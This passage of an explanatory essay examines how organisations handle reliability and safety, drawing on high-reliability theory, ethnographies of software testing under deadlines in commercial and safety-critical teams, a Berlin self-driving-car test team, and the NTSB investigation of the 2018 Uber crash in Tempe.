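Catastrophes are too rare for a survey like this to measure, and fieldworkers will probably never see one. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a catastrophe however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. If Perrow is right, a perfect record at such a plant may only mean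 that its accident has not happened yet.

The political scientist Scott Sagan directly challenged the Berkeley group in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a history of close calls with US nuclear weapons, although none had ever detonated by accident. He called the Berkeley view optimistic and Perrow's pessimistic, and thought the evidence favoured Perrow. Sagan has also argued that backups can make a system less safe, because they add complexity and people may take less care when they know someone else is checking.

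Todd La Porte of the Berkeley group replied in 1994 that the two theories did not compete. He said the group had taken up Perrow's work by asking why some organisations had fewer accidents than it predicted. Perrow rejected this and accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. The carrier article gives some support to this charge because it appeared in a Navy journal and thanked the Navy as "our gracious host". But it also reported the shortened training and the grounding, which the Navy had little reason to advertise. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, adds that Perrow and Sagan relied on documents written after the event, whereas the Berkeley group watched ordinary work.

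The group's choice of cases is a more serious problem. It picked organisations that already had excellent records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. Constant training and mutual checking may be just as common in organisations that later have a disaster. The researchers also studied only part of each organisation. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are one of many complex tasks on a carrier, along with navigation and weapons handling. Gene Rochlin, one of the group's founders, came to regret the label and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better, because it describes what these organisations try to do without claiming that they succeed.

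A clean record is better evidence about some risks than others. A million settings without a lost aircraft make it unlikely that such losses happen more than about three times in a million. But the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how often the crew came close to losing one. A nuclear plant's record is much weaker evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. A plant with a 1% chance of one each year would still have about an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without any, compared with 98% for a plant ten times safer. NASA had even less evidence when Mulloy pointed to 24 successful shuttle flights. A shuttle with a one in 20 chance of disaster on each flight would still have had about a 29% chance of completing all 24.

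## Testing and deadlines in commercial software companies

Most commercial software fails often, unlike nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, and the worst result is usually an annoyed customer. Fieldworkers in commercial software teams have observed how engineers handle testing and deadlines when most mistakes do little harm. Their observations are a useful baseline for studying trades where mistakes can kill.

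### A small company tests its product

In *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing*, Martin, Rooksby and colleagues (2007) describe a company they call W1REsys, which had seven full-time employees, four of them programmers. Its product let other businesses write an application once and run it on many kinds of mobile phone and pocket computer. The researchers spent 30 days there between July 2005 and April 2006.

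The programmers at W1REsys had automatic tests for individual pieces of code and reran them whenever they added something new. They tested the whole system much less formally, in whatever time was left between finishing the code and releasing it. They listed things to try on a whiteboard and decided what counted as a pass as they went along, whereas textbooks tell testers to decide in advance what they will test and what counts as a pass.

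One new feature let customers' applications fetch data from web services, which are programs other companies run on the internet. No particular customer had specified it. After a whole day of planning, the programmers still did not know whether it could work with every web service. They eventually built an automatic tool for simple requests and left customers to write the complex ones by hand.

Paul, the most experienced programmer, tested the feature with free services from two companies. On a pocket computer, he could monitor the network traffic and see whether a test had failed because no answer came back or because the program had mishandled the answer. The phone did not allow this, so the team used trial and error. Both devices were working by late Friday afternoon, when the testing period was nearly over. The team had shown that the feature could work but had not searched widely for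 cases where it would fail. Paul thought it might be six months before any customer used it. The tests went into the documentation as demonstrations.

The second episode concerned the "push server", which sent messages to mobile devices. The old server used so much memory that it ran well for only a couple of days, and Gordon, who looked after customers, had been getting phone calls at six in the morning. The programmers took three months to rebuild it instead of the three or four weeks Gordon had predicted.

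To test the new server, five people each sent 1,000 simulated messages from their own computers, and all 5,000 arrived. When they doubled the load to 10,000, fifteen connections failed and a single failed message stopped the whole queue, a serious fault that the first test had missed. The programmers did not find out why the message had failed, but changed the server so that failed messages went to the back of the queue. In another test, the server delivered messages in the wrong order of priority, and a programmer found the cause by reading through the code. After a week of testing, the company could tell customers that the server handled 10,000 connections.

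W1REsys's programmers knew the textbook methods, and Martin and colleagues explain why they did not follow them. Customers gave only general impressions of what they wanted, too vague to test against. Testing time was short, and urgent repairs for major customers used up some of it. Those customers' needs also determined the release dates. The company depended on venture capital and needed new features to show to buyers, so a test that doubled as a demonstration was more useful to it than one that only found faults. *Cooperative Work in Software Testing* (Martin, Rooksby and colleagues, 2008) reports that when one programmer produced a pile of cards describing faults, another complained, "we're testing, not finding faults!"

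These reasons explain why the company tested as it did, but they are weaker evidence that the testing was good enough. The researchers had the impression that the company kept its bugs at a manageable level, but they did not count the faults that reached customers.

### Tests that teams put off

*Testing in the Wild* (Rooksby, Rouncefield and Sommerville, 2009) compares the same company with three other projects, none of them safety-critical. Two were open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and modify. The third was a student-records system at a Scottish university with more than 25,000 students.

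At the small company, the programmers discovered that their product worked badly on a virtual machine, a computer simulated inside another computer. They didn't ask whether this mattered until they had failed to find an easy fix. They then decided that customers would hardly ever use a virtual machine, recorded the fault as a known issue and waited to see if anyone called about it.

The university postponed a load test, which checks how a system performs with many users at once. It had recently tested its computing infrastructure and did not expect the first phase of the project to add much traffic. The project was at least a year behind schedule, and managers had cut testing time to meet deadlines that the academic calendar made hard to move. Of the four teams, only this one struggled to do as much testing as it thought necessary.

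On one of the open-source projects, a programmer told the researchers in an interview that 77 tests were failing and that things had "been broken for months and months". Members received the test results by email, and a colleague had changed the email to highlight new failures, which made the old ones easier to ignore. NASA's booster engineers got used to eroded O-rings in a similar way. But the open-source programmers could see the whole list of failures and repair them at any time, and waiting was unlikely to hurt anyone.

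Teams put tests off, sometimes indefinitely, but rarely decided that a test was unnecessary. Rooksby and colleagues describe this as satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good-enough option when nobody can work out the best one. People usually gave reasons for waiting. The university also planned to reconsider load testing after the first phase, while the small company relied on customers to complain.

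Recent interviews suggest that these habits have lasted. For *Exploring Emotional Intelligence in Software Testing*, Martinez Montes, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 testers in Sweden. When requirements changed under deadline pressure, the testers often ran the "must-pass" tests first and left unusual cases for later. Swillus, Hoda and Zaidman (2026) interviewed 19 developers for *On the emergence of testing strategies* and concluded that teams develop a testing strategy gradually, in response to their circumstances, rather than planning it deliberately. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) found that developers using these assistants shifted towards checking code, and 82% reported spending less time writing it.

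### Decisions at a telecommunications company

*Why Good Developers Write Bad Code* (Lavallée and Robillard, 2015) is a study of eight developers at a large telecommunications company who were rebuilding its work-order management software. The company had abandoned an earlier attempt in 2012. An observer attended 36 weekly status meetings between January and November 2014.

The new program relied on another piece of software that badly needed repair. Repairing it properly required a formal request and about 20 person-days of work, charged to the team's project budget. The developers instead spent about five days writing a "wrapper", extra code that rearranged the faulty software's data for their own use. Other teams had done the same, and the software now had about 12 wrappers. If each took five days, the company had spent 60 person-days avoiding a 20-day repair. "Eventually, one team will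 need to bear the cost of fixing this," the developers said, but no team wanted to go over budget to do it. This is a workaround in Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's narrow sense, because each wrapper let one team continue its work but left the fault for the next team to deal with.

Another decision concerned data that the program exchanged with an outside supplier's software. The original design let the program reject any value that was not on a fixed list. But the supplier charged for every change to the list, and the changes became slow and expensive. The team replaced the list with a free-text field. This was cheaper in the short term, but the program could no longer check the entries, and a misspelt one might cause an error elsewhere much later.

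Contracts delayed security testing. Other companies hosted some of the code, and the original agreements did not let the team test it for vulnerabilities. Both sides had to review the contracts first, so the tests happened very late. A quick, superficial test then found more than 350 vulnerabilities in one outside library, which the company was already using in live systems. Whoever negotiated the contracts had left this testing out; the developers had not chosen to skip it. Lavallée and Robillard recommend including testers in such negotiations.

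The team also had trouble with rules that were too strict. After poorly tested code seriously disrupted live systems, the company introduced a demanding procedure for changing code outside the developers' own computers, and applied it even when a team was setting up a test environment for the first time. The procedure and repeated misunderstandings delayed the work for weeks, and by the time one environment was usable, the team had to hand it over to somebody else. After about two months of these problems, a senior operations manager asked to be called whenever another came up, and the problems were solved within a week. The American nuclear plants Bourrier studied had made someone with similar authority available from the start.

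Lavallée and Robillard first blamed tight budgets for patches like the wrapper, but the developers told them deadlines were the bigger problem. The observer saw only the meetings, about an hour a week, and did not know many of the technical terms. However, two managers confirmed the main problems, and 13 workers at an unrelated public-sector organisation recognised all of them. The study did not measure how many defects the wrapper or the free-text field later caused, so the harm to quality is mostly a reasonable prediction.

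### Interruptions and quiet hours

Perlow (1999), in *The Time Famine*, studied 17 people writing the software for a colour laser printer at a large American corporation called "Ditto". The company usually took three to five years to develop a product but allowed nine months for this one. Perlow was there about four days a week throughout. Each of the 12 engineers also kept a diary on three randomly chosen days, wearing a watch that beeped every hour as a reminder.

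The engineers spent almost 60% of their time working alone, but three quarters of their uninterrupted periods lasted an hour or less. They rated 96% of their interactions with colleagues as helpful to someone but only 10% as urgent, and said most could have waited. Since 95% of the interactions were unplanned, the engineers could not tell when they would have an hour to concentrate.

Perlow describes a vicious cycle. An engineer dropped planned work to deal with a crisis, such as a manager's sudden request for a demonstration. The planned work then fell behind until it became a crisis too, and the engineer interrupted colleagues to get it finished, which put their work behind as well. Managers made this worse by rewarding heroic effort. In their confidential rankings, the comments on all the top ten engineers mentioned long hours, and the top two reportedly worked 80 to 100 hours a week.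 When the only engineer who knew the new technology had trouble finding time to help everyone else, the software manager told him to do it "on your own time".

The same habits made it hard to prevent problems. In September, one engineer who had to use an unfamiliar program asked for access to its telephone help line, which cost $5,000. Her managers refused until December, when she was desperately behind and had already solved most of the problems herself. Another engineer's manager wanted some software ready for a meeting at 8:30 the next morning. The engineer knew this was almost impossible but agreed, so the manager could not tell that the promise was unrealistic. The software was not working until about 11:30.

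Perlow and the engineers then tried fixed quiet hours. In the first phase, nobody was to interrupt anyone before noon on three days a week. In the second, 11 am to 3 pm every day was for interactions and the rest of the day was quiet. The third phase repeated the first. Ten of the 17 people rated their productivity as above average in the first phase, seven in the second and 11 in the third. Managers also checked on the engineers less often. The printer was only the second product in the division's history to launch on time, and the division's vice president credited quiet time.

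This is weak evidence that quiet time caused the result, because people rated themselves and there was no comparison team. Little of the effect remained six months after the launch. When the next product fell behind, managers brought quiet time back, but the engineers ignored it and told Perlow they had no incentive to follow it. But managers were still checking on people less often two years later. Perlow concluded that a new timetable would not last while crises and rewards for heroic effort continued.

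### Is improvisation a strength?

Lopez, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for socio-technical resilience in software engineering*, are more positive about improvisation. They reanalysed three sets of their own fieldwork from 2003 to 2019 using ideas from resilience engineering. Researchers in this branch of safety science study how people keep a system working by adapting to surprises, and accept that this may sometimes require breaking procedures.

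In one episode, a developer noticed that a task was taking much longer than estimated and asked the colleague who had written the task card. The estimate was based on a different design, which nobody had documented. The developer decided to continue with the new design.

Another developer copied a file into the wrong folder on a test server and broke a service that the team had promised to keep running. An automatic process had deleted the backups, and the developer lacked permission to repair the service another way. It stayed down overnight. The team then shelved the task and restored the old code.

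In the third episode, a team kept missing its targets because clients phoned its members directly with bugs and requests. The team wrote its own definition of when a task was "done" and pinned it up where everyone could see it. This might have made its planning more honest or lowered its standard, depending on whether the team dropped any checks.

Lopez and colleagues count an adaptation as resilient if it solves a problem so that development can progress. By that measure, all 12 of the telecommunications company's wrappers succeeded. They acknowledge other possible goals, such as value to customers, and present the study as preliminary. They also picked episodes to illustrate their idea, just as Lavallée and Robillard picked decisions that seemed harmful, so neither study can show how often improvisation helps.

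The two readings differ mainly because they take different consequences of improvising into account. The team that restored its old code saw the failure quickly and gave up a task to repair it. The developers who wrote the wrapper saved themselves about 15 days and left the fault for others. Perlow's engineers were also good at getting through crises, but the interruptions led to the next crisis, which anyone who watched only one rescue would have missed. Improvisation is therefore more likely to be a strength when the people who improvise soon learn whether it worked and have to deal with the consequences if it did not.

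Customer complaints give a software company some of this feedback. W1REsys could reasonably leave the virtual-machine fault alone, because anyone affected would notice it and probably call. The 350 vulnerabilities were different, because software with a security hole can work normally until somebody attacks it. Waiting for complaints is also unacceptable when the first sign of a fault may be a death, which is one reason some safety-critical software must be certified before use.

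## Teams that write safety-critical software

Software is safety-critical if a fault in it could harm people or the environment, as in an insulin pump, a railway signal or an aircraft's flight controls. Its makers usually have to show that they followed a safety standard, and in many industries an outside authority must certify the product before anyone can use it. Their engineers therefore spend a lot of time on analyses, records and reviews that the programmers at W1REsys did without.

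Hazard analysis is the search for ways a product could cause harm. *Communication channels in safety analysis* (Wang, Graziotin and colleagues, 2018) describes how it runs through a whole project. At the start, a safety expert and the people who deal with the customer work out what could go wrong and write safety requirements for the complete system. In HAZOP, a common method, analysts go through each part of a design and consider what would happen if, say, a flow were too high, too low or missing. Once the design is more detailed, engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the effects. They then test the code against the detailed requirements, and the customer or another department checks the finished system against the original ones. Auditors visit two or three times a year.

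Standards also require traceability, or records that link each requirement to the parts of the system that fulfil it. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) calls these links crucial for working out what a change will affect. Reviews must also be independent, so nobody may be the only person to check their own work.

Very few researchers have watched such teams for long, so most of the evidence comes from interviews. *Software Engineering of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), for example, relies on unstructured interviews with experienced engineers. Wang and colleagues surveyed 39 experts and interviewed 21, adding some direct observation. Confidentiality came first on their list of communication problems, and it also keeps researchers out. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), researchers approached 37 people, including many they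 had connections with, but only eight talked to them. Two wanted to see the questions first, to make sure they had approval to discuss the subject. Companies may be more wary of ethnographers, who ask to see far more than interviewers do, because a company that admits it knew about a risk may be liable for it.

*Trusting Computers Through Trusting Humans* draws on one author's work in the quality assurance of software for aeroplane flight systems. A tool generated the code from a high-level design, but quality assurance required people to understand and trust the code. *Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2021) is a case study of trust in automated tools at NASA. *Life and AI at NASA* (Ostrowska, 2026) is a full ethnography of how the agency's scientists and engineers make tools for exploring other worlds.

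### What certification does to the pace of work

*Challenges in Flexible Safety-Critical Software Development* (Pedersen Notander, Höst and Runeson, 2013) examines how certification and development affect each other. It draws on interviews of about an hour each with five safety managers and software or system architects at four companies that made industrial robots, railway signals, process controllers and aircraft systems.

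The safety manager at the process-control company said the cost of certifying changes depended on the number of releases, not on how much work went into each. A company that releases twelve small changes separately therefore pays about twelve times as much for certification as one that releases them together. Pedersen Notander and colleagues see this mainly as an obstacle to flexibility, but it could also affect safety. A fix for a known fault may have to wait for the next big release, and engineers have more places to look when something goes wrong in a release with many changes.

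The railway company reduced the problem by building its software in layers, with the most general functions at the bottom. It could change an upper layer without recertifying the ones below, although it still had to certify the complete system for each customer.

Some standards leave companies more freedom than others. The process-control company's standard prescribed methods, and its certifier insisted that engineers finish the design before writing any code. The manager found this difficult, perhaps because the same engineers did both jobs. The aircraft company's standard set objectives without prescribing how to reach them. Its teams planned their work in short cycles, and the safety manager saw no conflict with the standard. But the evidence from each company comes from a single person, and the difference could also come from the certifiers or the companies themselves.

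Both managers said that traceability took a lot of time. At the process-control company, engineers probably would not have done it without the standard. At the railway company, a software architect described another side effect of detailed records. Testers needed more information than the specifications contained, so the company added it. Testing then became more about finding mismatches between the code and the specification than about finding errors in the code. Such testing will miss a fault that is also in the specification. The same weakness affected the shuttle boosters, where the paperwork was mostly in order and the accepted limits were the problem.

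Managers at one of the four companies pushed for shortcuts and cut key staff. This may have saved some money at first, but it later made larger changes harder to certify. Certification can thus create problems for a company that has neglected safety before anyone gets hurt, although here the problems came only when the company wanted to change the product.

### Short cycles inside a long plan

*Meshing Agile and Plan-Driven Development in Safety-Critical Software* (Heeager and Nielsen, 2020) gives the most detailed account of one team. They studied a large Danish pharmaceutical company developing a medical device with built-in software. More than 100 people worked on the project, and the software team grew to 30 during the study. The company had a long record of successful medical devices but little experience with software.

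Heeager and Nielsen conducted 27 interviews over almost two years, in two rounds almost a year apart. They also sat in on meetings and read internal documents, but the interviews were their main source. The company changed some of its practices after hearing the first results, so the researchers influenced what they later described.

The project as a whole followed the V-model, a fixed sequence that runs from requirements through design to code and then through several levels of testing. Each phase ended with a milestone, which a group could pass only by documenting that it had met its goals. The software team faced too much uncertainty to plan everything in advance, so its manager introduced Scrum, in which a team picks a small batch of tasks, completes them in a short "sprint", and then reviews the results and plans the next batch. The team settled on two-week sprints.

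Documentation was one of the hardest things to reconcile. The developers spent a lot of time writing documents that few people read, solely to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements for the device. They discussed problems, including safety problems, at their daily meetings and displayed their tasks on a board, so an inspector who read only the files would have learned little about how the team handled safety day to day.

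The documents formed a strict hierarchy, with the hazard analysis near the top and the detailed software design at the bottom. Changing a high-level document required approval from several groups, which took a long time. The team compromised by writing the low-level documents piece by piece during the sprints and mostly leaving the higher ones alone.

This did not help when the mistake was in a high-level document. A marketing group without software expertise had written the early requirements, and some turned out too specific or contradicted each other. The developers had no customer to ask. They tried to get someone from marketing to make day-to-day decisions about the product, but management would not pay for it. The job went to the team's software architect, who lacked the necessary knowledge and authority.

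The architect saw a danger in having the same person now describe how people would use the device and design the software to match, because any misunderstanding in the description would carry over into the design. The arrangement removed an independent check at the point where the team was least sure what the device should do. The software team persuaded the rest of the project to rewrite the requirements, but only late in the project. At the American nuclear plant A2, by contrast, a committee of top managers met every morning to approve such changes.

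The software team fitted its sprints inside the phases of the larger project, but the project's milestones still determined much of what went into the sprints. Before one milestone, the developers suddenly had to produce many documents, which delayed the product itself. The hardware and mechanics groups also kept interrupting to ask for test scripts. The software team asked them to send requests to one person, who would decide what could wait, but the groups repeatedly ignored this. Some interruptions were unavoidable because they concerned serious problems with the safety of the whole device.

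The developers and managers blamed much of this rigidity on the regulations, but the FDA's standard only recommended the V-model. Part of the rigidity came from the company's own habit, because it had used the model successfully for hardware and did not want to change it.

Deadlines hurt testing much as they did in ordinary commercial teams. The team's rules required a colleague to review every task. They also required unit tests, which check individual pieces of code, to reach "100% condition-decision coverage". This means that the tests make every condition in the code, and every decision built from those conditions, come out both true and false.

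Even full coverage can miss a dangerous fault. Suppose a device should give a dose only if the needle is in place *and* the patient has pressed the button. One test with both conditions true and another with both false would achieve full coverage. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the software would pass both tests but give a dose whenever the patient pressed the button, even without the needle in place.

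The team often fell short of full test coverage. Some developers lacked testing skills, and many started on new functions before testing the old ones. Managers encouraged this because they wanted new features in the prototype to show to senior management and marketing staff. The process manager worked hard to convince them that testing mattered as much as new features, but succeeded only very late in the project.

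Developers therefore passed on code that they had not properly tested, and later tests of the whole system found many errors. By then each correction had to go through a formal procedure, which slowed the work further. At W1REsys, a test that the programmers skipped might never happen, but at this company a separate group did much of the later testing to comply with the FDA's rules. The delay in unit testing therefore took up the company's time but did not leave the code unchecked. Heeager and Nielsen studied the device while it was still in development, so they could not establish whether any faults got past the later tests.

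They suggest putting safety requirements at the top of the hierarchy, where they are hard to change, and ordinary functions lower down. This would have spared the team some long approvals. Somebody would still have to check that a change to an ordinary function did not create a new hazard.

### Learning from failures at a space research centre

Engineers in many fields investigate failures to prevent future ones. Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Software Failures*, expected to find good examples of this in the flight software department of a national space research centre, which supported about 15 space missions. They interviewed ten of its engineers and conducted five more interviews at four other organisations in defence, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry.

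They call all of these high-reliability organisations, but they chose the space centre for the missions it supports and its responsibility for software quality, not for having unusually few accidents.

None of the ten engineers knew of a formal process for learning from failures. They fixed the fault and moved on, and half said that nobody wrote the lessons down. The lessons they did record were spread over a wiki, meeting notes, project files and code comments, where colleagues struggled to find them. Most lessons passed from person to person at daily meetings, over coffee or by knocking on the door of the most experienced engineer, whom everyone named as the person to ask. In the interviews, only that engineer mentioned questionnaires that teams were supposed to use to learn from failures.

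All ten engineers had seen the same kinds of failure more than once. In one case, a project manager called in distress because a satellite would not start, and the senior engineer recognised a failure that had been fixed three months earlier. This time the department set up a modelling group, a test process and a research project. A few other serious failures led to lasting changes, but usually because somebody took a personal interest.

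Six of the ten said that people often joined and left, taking their knowledge with them. One had started under a senior colleague who soon left, and said that "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds". Turnover was also high on the aircraft carriers, but teaching was part of nearly everyone's job there. At the space centre, newcomers had to know whom to ask.

Every engineer also mentioned a lack of time. Most worked on research as well as software, often for several projects at once. Funding normally ended with the project, just when a team would look back at what had gone wrong. Some feared that a formal review would become one more tedious meeting, while others thought it would save time in the end because teams lost so much time repeating mistakes. The centre had a software guideline of 150 to 200 pages with instructions for engineers to document problems, but nobody enforced it.

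Some engineers thought that mistakes in software mattered less because software was easy to update. The centre's hardware groups lost money on every mistake and kept a record of typical faults. But one software engineer pointed out that getting approval to update equipment on the space station could take six months to a year. As at the process-control company, changing the code could be easier than the rest of the update.

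Only ten people were interviewed, and two of them were co-authors of the study. These two had supervised the lead author's internship at the centre and suggested whom to interview. They took no part in the analysis but commented on the findings. Their involvement may have biased the study in the centre's favour, so the unflattering results are fairly credible.

The explanation is less certain. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues attribute the recurring failures to a lack of structured processes for learning from them. But they did not count failures or compare the department with a similar one that had such a process. One of their interviews outside the centre suggests that a process may not be enough. An engineer in the car industry described several formal investigations that had all found the same root cause, but said the company never prioritised fixing it and the failures continued.

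## Self-driving cars: a Berlin test team and the companies

Developers of self-driving cars have to test them on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part, before anyone can show that the cars are safe. The main protection during these tests is the safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and must take over when the car makes a mistake. Göde Both watched safety drivers at work in a university project in Berlin. The evidence from companies is more limited and comes mainly from social scientists employed by Nissan, interviews about crash data, and investigations of two serious accidents in the United States.

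### A team with a permit and little money

The AutoNOMOS project belonged to the computer science institute of the Freie Universität Berlin. Its main car was a Volkswagen Passat estate called MadeInGermany, or MiG. It carried radar, laser scanners, a very precise satellite-positioning receiver and a laptop that could control the steering, accelerator and brakes.

The ethnographer, Both, had just finished a computer science degree. The project's head, Raúl Rojas, agreed to the visits because the study could serve as "project documentation". The visits took place between June 2012 and November 2015, mostly outside teaching terms, and Both filmed five test drives and recorded nine interviews. The engineers tended to be frank about the car's limits with a fellow computer scientist, though one of them suspected Both of plagiarising his doctoral thesis. All the team members' names except Rojas's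 are pseudonyms.

The fieldwork began just after the end of a €2.2 million project that had paid for 12 researchers and eight student assistants. Many of them left for well-paid jobs in the car industry. Funders rejected many of the team's new applications, and Rojas said funders now regarded self-driving cars as the industry's responsibility. The core team shrank from eight people to five during the study, and it often cancelled its weekly meeting because nobody had anything to present. In August 2013 one engineer, Stefan, complained that the team had been showing the car to the press for two years while development was "standing still".

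Funding problems can affect safety even when nobody faces a deadline. The team lost people who knew the car well, though Both does not report that it dropped any safety checks. One temporary member, who worked on the project two days a week, needed three months to get to know the code. Those who stayed spent most of their time fixing software, keeping the car running and preparing demonstrations.

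The team needed a special permit to test the car on public roads, which required a licensed workshop to approve the modifications. Stefan said in an interview that automotive engineers at another Berlin university and the workshop at the team's own university had both refused to sign, because they did not want to be liable for changes they had not made. The person who sold the team its tyres finally signed because he or she was fond of the project. The signature satisfied the authorities, but it is weak evidence that the modifications were sound.

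The team also had to show that the car was no more dangerous than an ordinary one. Inspectors from the TÜV, a German technical inspection agency, tested this on a disused airfield. They had the system turn the steering wheel right round while the car was moving, and Thomas, the project's first safety driver, had to regain control. The team's safety plan required tests in simulation and on closed ground before any drive in traffic. It also required a "system observer" in the car with the safety driver. The observer, whom the team called the co-pilot, monitored the laptop. If the driver pressed the brake or accelerator, the laptop temporarily lost control of the car. Emergency switches could also disconnect the laptop.

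These precautions protected the public by making sure a person could overrule the software, so the software did not have to be reliable. Thomas said the team deliberately left some safety problems to industry, such as how to make a third laptop take over if two failed. The inspectors and others had asked how anyone could prove that a gigantic neural network would always work. "So we're not even asking that kind of question," Thomas said, because the team first wanted to see whether the approach could work at all. This division of labour was reasonable for a research project, but it made safety on the road depend heavily on the two people in the car.

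### What the software left out

The car could drive itself only on routes the team had already driven and mapped to within a few centimetres. The map showed the lanes, the traffic lights and which road had priority at each junction. During a drive, the laptop calculated the car's position on the map and turned whatever the sensors detected into "obstacles", each with a position, a direction and a speed. It then planned a path and applied the traffic rules the engineers had programmed. Both compares the car to a tram running on invisible tracks.

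If the calculated position was wrong, the car drove in the wrong place. On a demonstration drive in March 2014, Michael, the safety driver that day, counted down from three, flicked a switch and let go of the steering wheel. He soon had to take it back because the car was not keeping to its lane. A problem with the satellite data had caused the laptop to calculate that the car was on the other side of the grass strip dividing the road. The crew stopped, fixed the problem quickly and continued.

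A story popular with the team described a different failure, in which the car's position was correct. During the car's first autonomous drive on Berlin's city motorway, heavy snow hid the lane markings. The other drivers slowed down and formed two queues across the three lanes. The car kept to the original middle lane and drove between the queues. The software had registered the other cars as obstacles, but none of them blocked its planned path, so it did not change course. It could not infer from their positions that the lanes had effectively moved.

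Both heard this story from Michael and did not witness the drive. Team members told such stories often, and details may have changed in retelling. The story is better evidence of what the engineers thought was worth passing on to newcomers than of what happened on the drive. Newcomers could learn from it that correct positioning was not enough.

Both did witness a similar problem from inside the car. As the car approached a side street whose traffic had priority, its software detected another car there and slowed down to give way. The other driver waved them ahead. A human driver would have waved back and driven on, but the software only registered an obstacle on a road with priority. Michael took over and explained to a visiting journalist that "otherwise the car would have waited forever".

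The traffic code prescribes how people should drive, but drivers constantly adjust it among themselves. The team had programmed the car to follow the code, so the safety driver had to make the adjustments. Michael could do this smoothly because he knew from experience how the software would respond.

### An unexplained braking

Before another demonstration for a journalist, Michael and a colleague, Christian, took the car out to check that everything still worked. It braked briefly in the middle of a U-turn, though no road user was in the way. "Every time, he sees something here," said Michael. The crew often called the car "he", which saved them from saying which part of the system they meant.

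Christian suggested that the sensors had mistaken the kerb for an obstacle. Michael thought a bush or a tree was more likely, and pointed out that the laptop showed something on the road that they had to give way to. They were still looking at the screen when the car stopped at a traffic light. They agreed that the braking was not worth more attention because the underlying problem would soon be solved.

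The booster engineers at NASA and Thiokol had also come to accept a recurring anomaly for which they had a plausible explanation. But Both's video captured only a few minutes, so it cannot show whether the Berlin team's standards had slipped over time. The fault made the car brake too much, which could get it hit from behind, even though braking too much seems safer than braking too little. Every safety driver mentioned being hit from behind as an example of the worst that could happen.

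Michael knew where to expect the car to brake and could check the road behind beforehand. The same fault would have been more dangerous with a new safety driver. A driver's tacit knowledge can therefore make a faulty system look safer than it is, especially in a team whose experienced members are leaving.

### The safety driver's dilemma

Waiting longer before taking over lets a safety driver learn more about whether the car can cope on its own, but leaves less time to prevent a crash.

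Thomas compared the job to a driving instructor's, except that learners are more predictable. Software might wrench the steering wheel to one side for no reason, which a learner is unlikely to do. Thomas therefore kept imagining the worst thing the car could do at that moment and considering whether it would endanger anyone. For example, when another driver cut in, the software would brake to restore a safe distance. If someone was following closely, the safety driver might not have time to prevent a collision. Thomas sometimes took over before this could happen, and admitted that doing so might have been too cautious.

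The co-pilot made these decisions easier. Before handing over control, the safety driver checked that nobody was following closely and asked the co-pilot what the laptop would make the car do. A planned speed of zero, for instance, would stop the car in the middle of traffic. During the drive, the co-pilot announced turns and lane changes so that they would not surprise the driver. *Accomplishing Autonomous Driving* compares the safety driver, with hands held just off the wheel, to someone trying to stop a child from falling during its first steps.

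Experience helped safety drivers anticipate mistakes, but could also make them less attentive. In February 2013 Michael said that a safety driver "relatively quickly" develops great trust in the car. Michael knew that it made mistakes, but also knew how it reacted in different situations. Driving could become dangerously routine, so Michael tried to remember that every drive was a trial in which something unforeseen could go wrong.

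This habit was sensible, but it depended on attention, which routine tends to reduce. The interviews show how safety drivers thought they should behave, which may differ from what they did on uneventful drives. Five filmed drives are too few to measure whether their attention faded. The crews had some advantages, since their test routes were at most several kilometres long and a second expert was always in the car.

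### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one person on board, when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in detail.

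The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) and was roughly 110 metres away from her. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined a collision was imminent, preventing one would have required harder braking than Uber's system allowed. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, whom the company called the operator.

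The operator had been looking down towards a mobile phone near the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car was a modified Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had deactivated both without fully replacing their functions. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available while its own system was driving.

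Uber had also cut the number of operators in the car from two to one in late 2017, a few months before the crash. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably have noticed someone repeatedly looking at a phone. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but managers rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB found that removing the second operator had worsened the effects of this poor supervision.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system. She would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been attentive. But the NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had not developed effective measures against this, and its safety culture was inadequate, with a lack of staff trained or experienced in safety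 management, for example. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

Michael had described the same risk in Berlin five years before the crash, so Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would stop paying attention. It had removed or disabled several safeguards that might have protected people when they did. That does not excuse the operator for looking at a phone, but a more careful replacement would have had the same monotonous job and little supervision.

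Uber's managers rarely watched the recordings of operators, so the company missed a chance to find out, before anyone was hurt, how often operators looked away on drives that ended safely.

Afterwards the NTSB recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require companies to submit a safety self-assessment for tests on public roads. The requirement would make companies write down how they plan to manage the risks, but it is a weaker check than the one in Berlin, where inspectors made the car malfunction and tested whether the driver could regain control.

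### Turning road customs into rules

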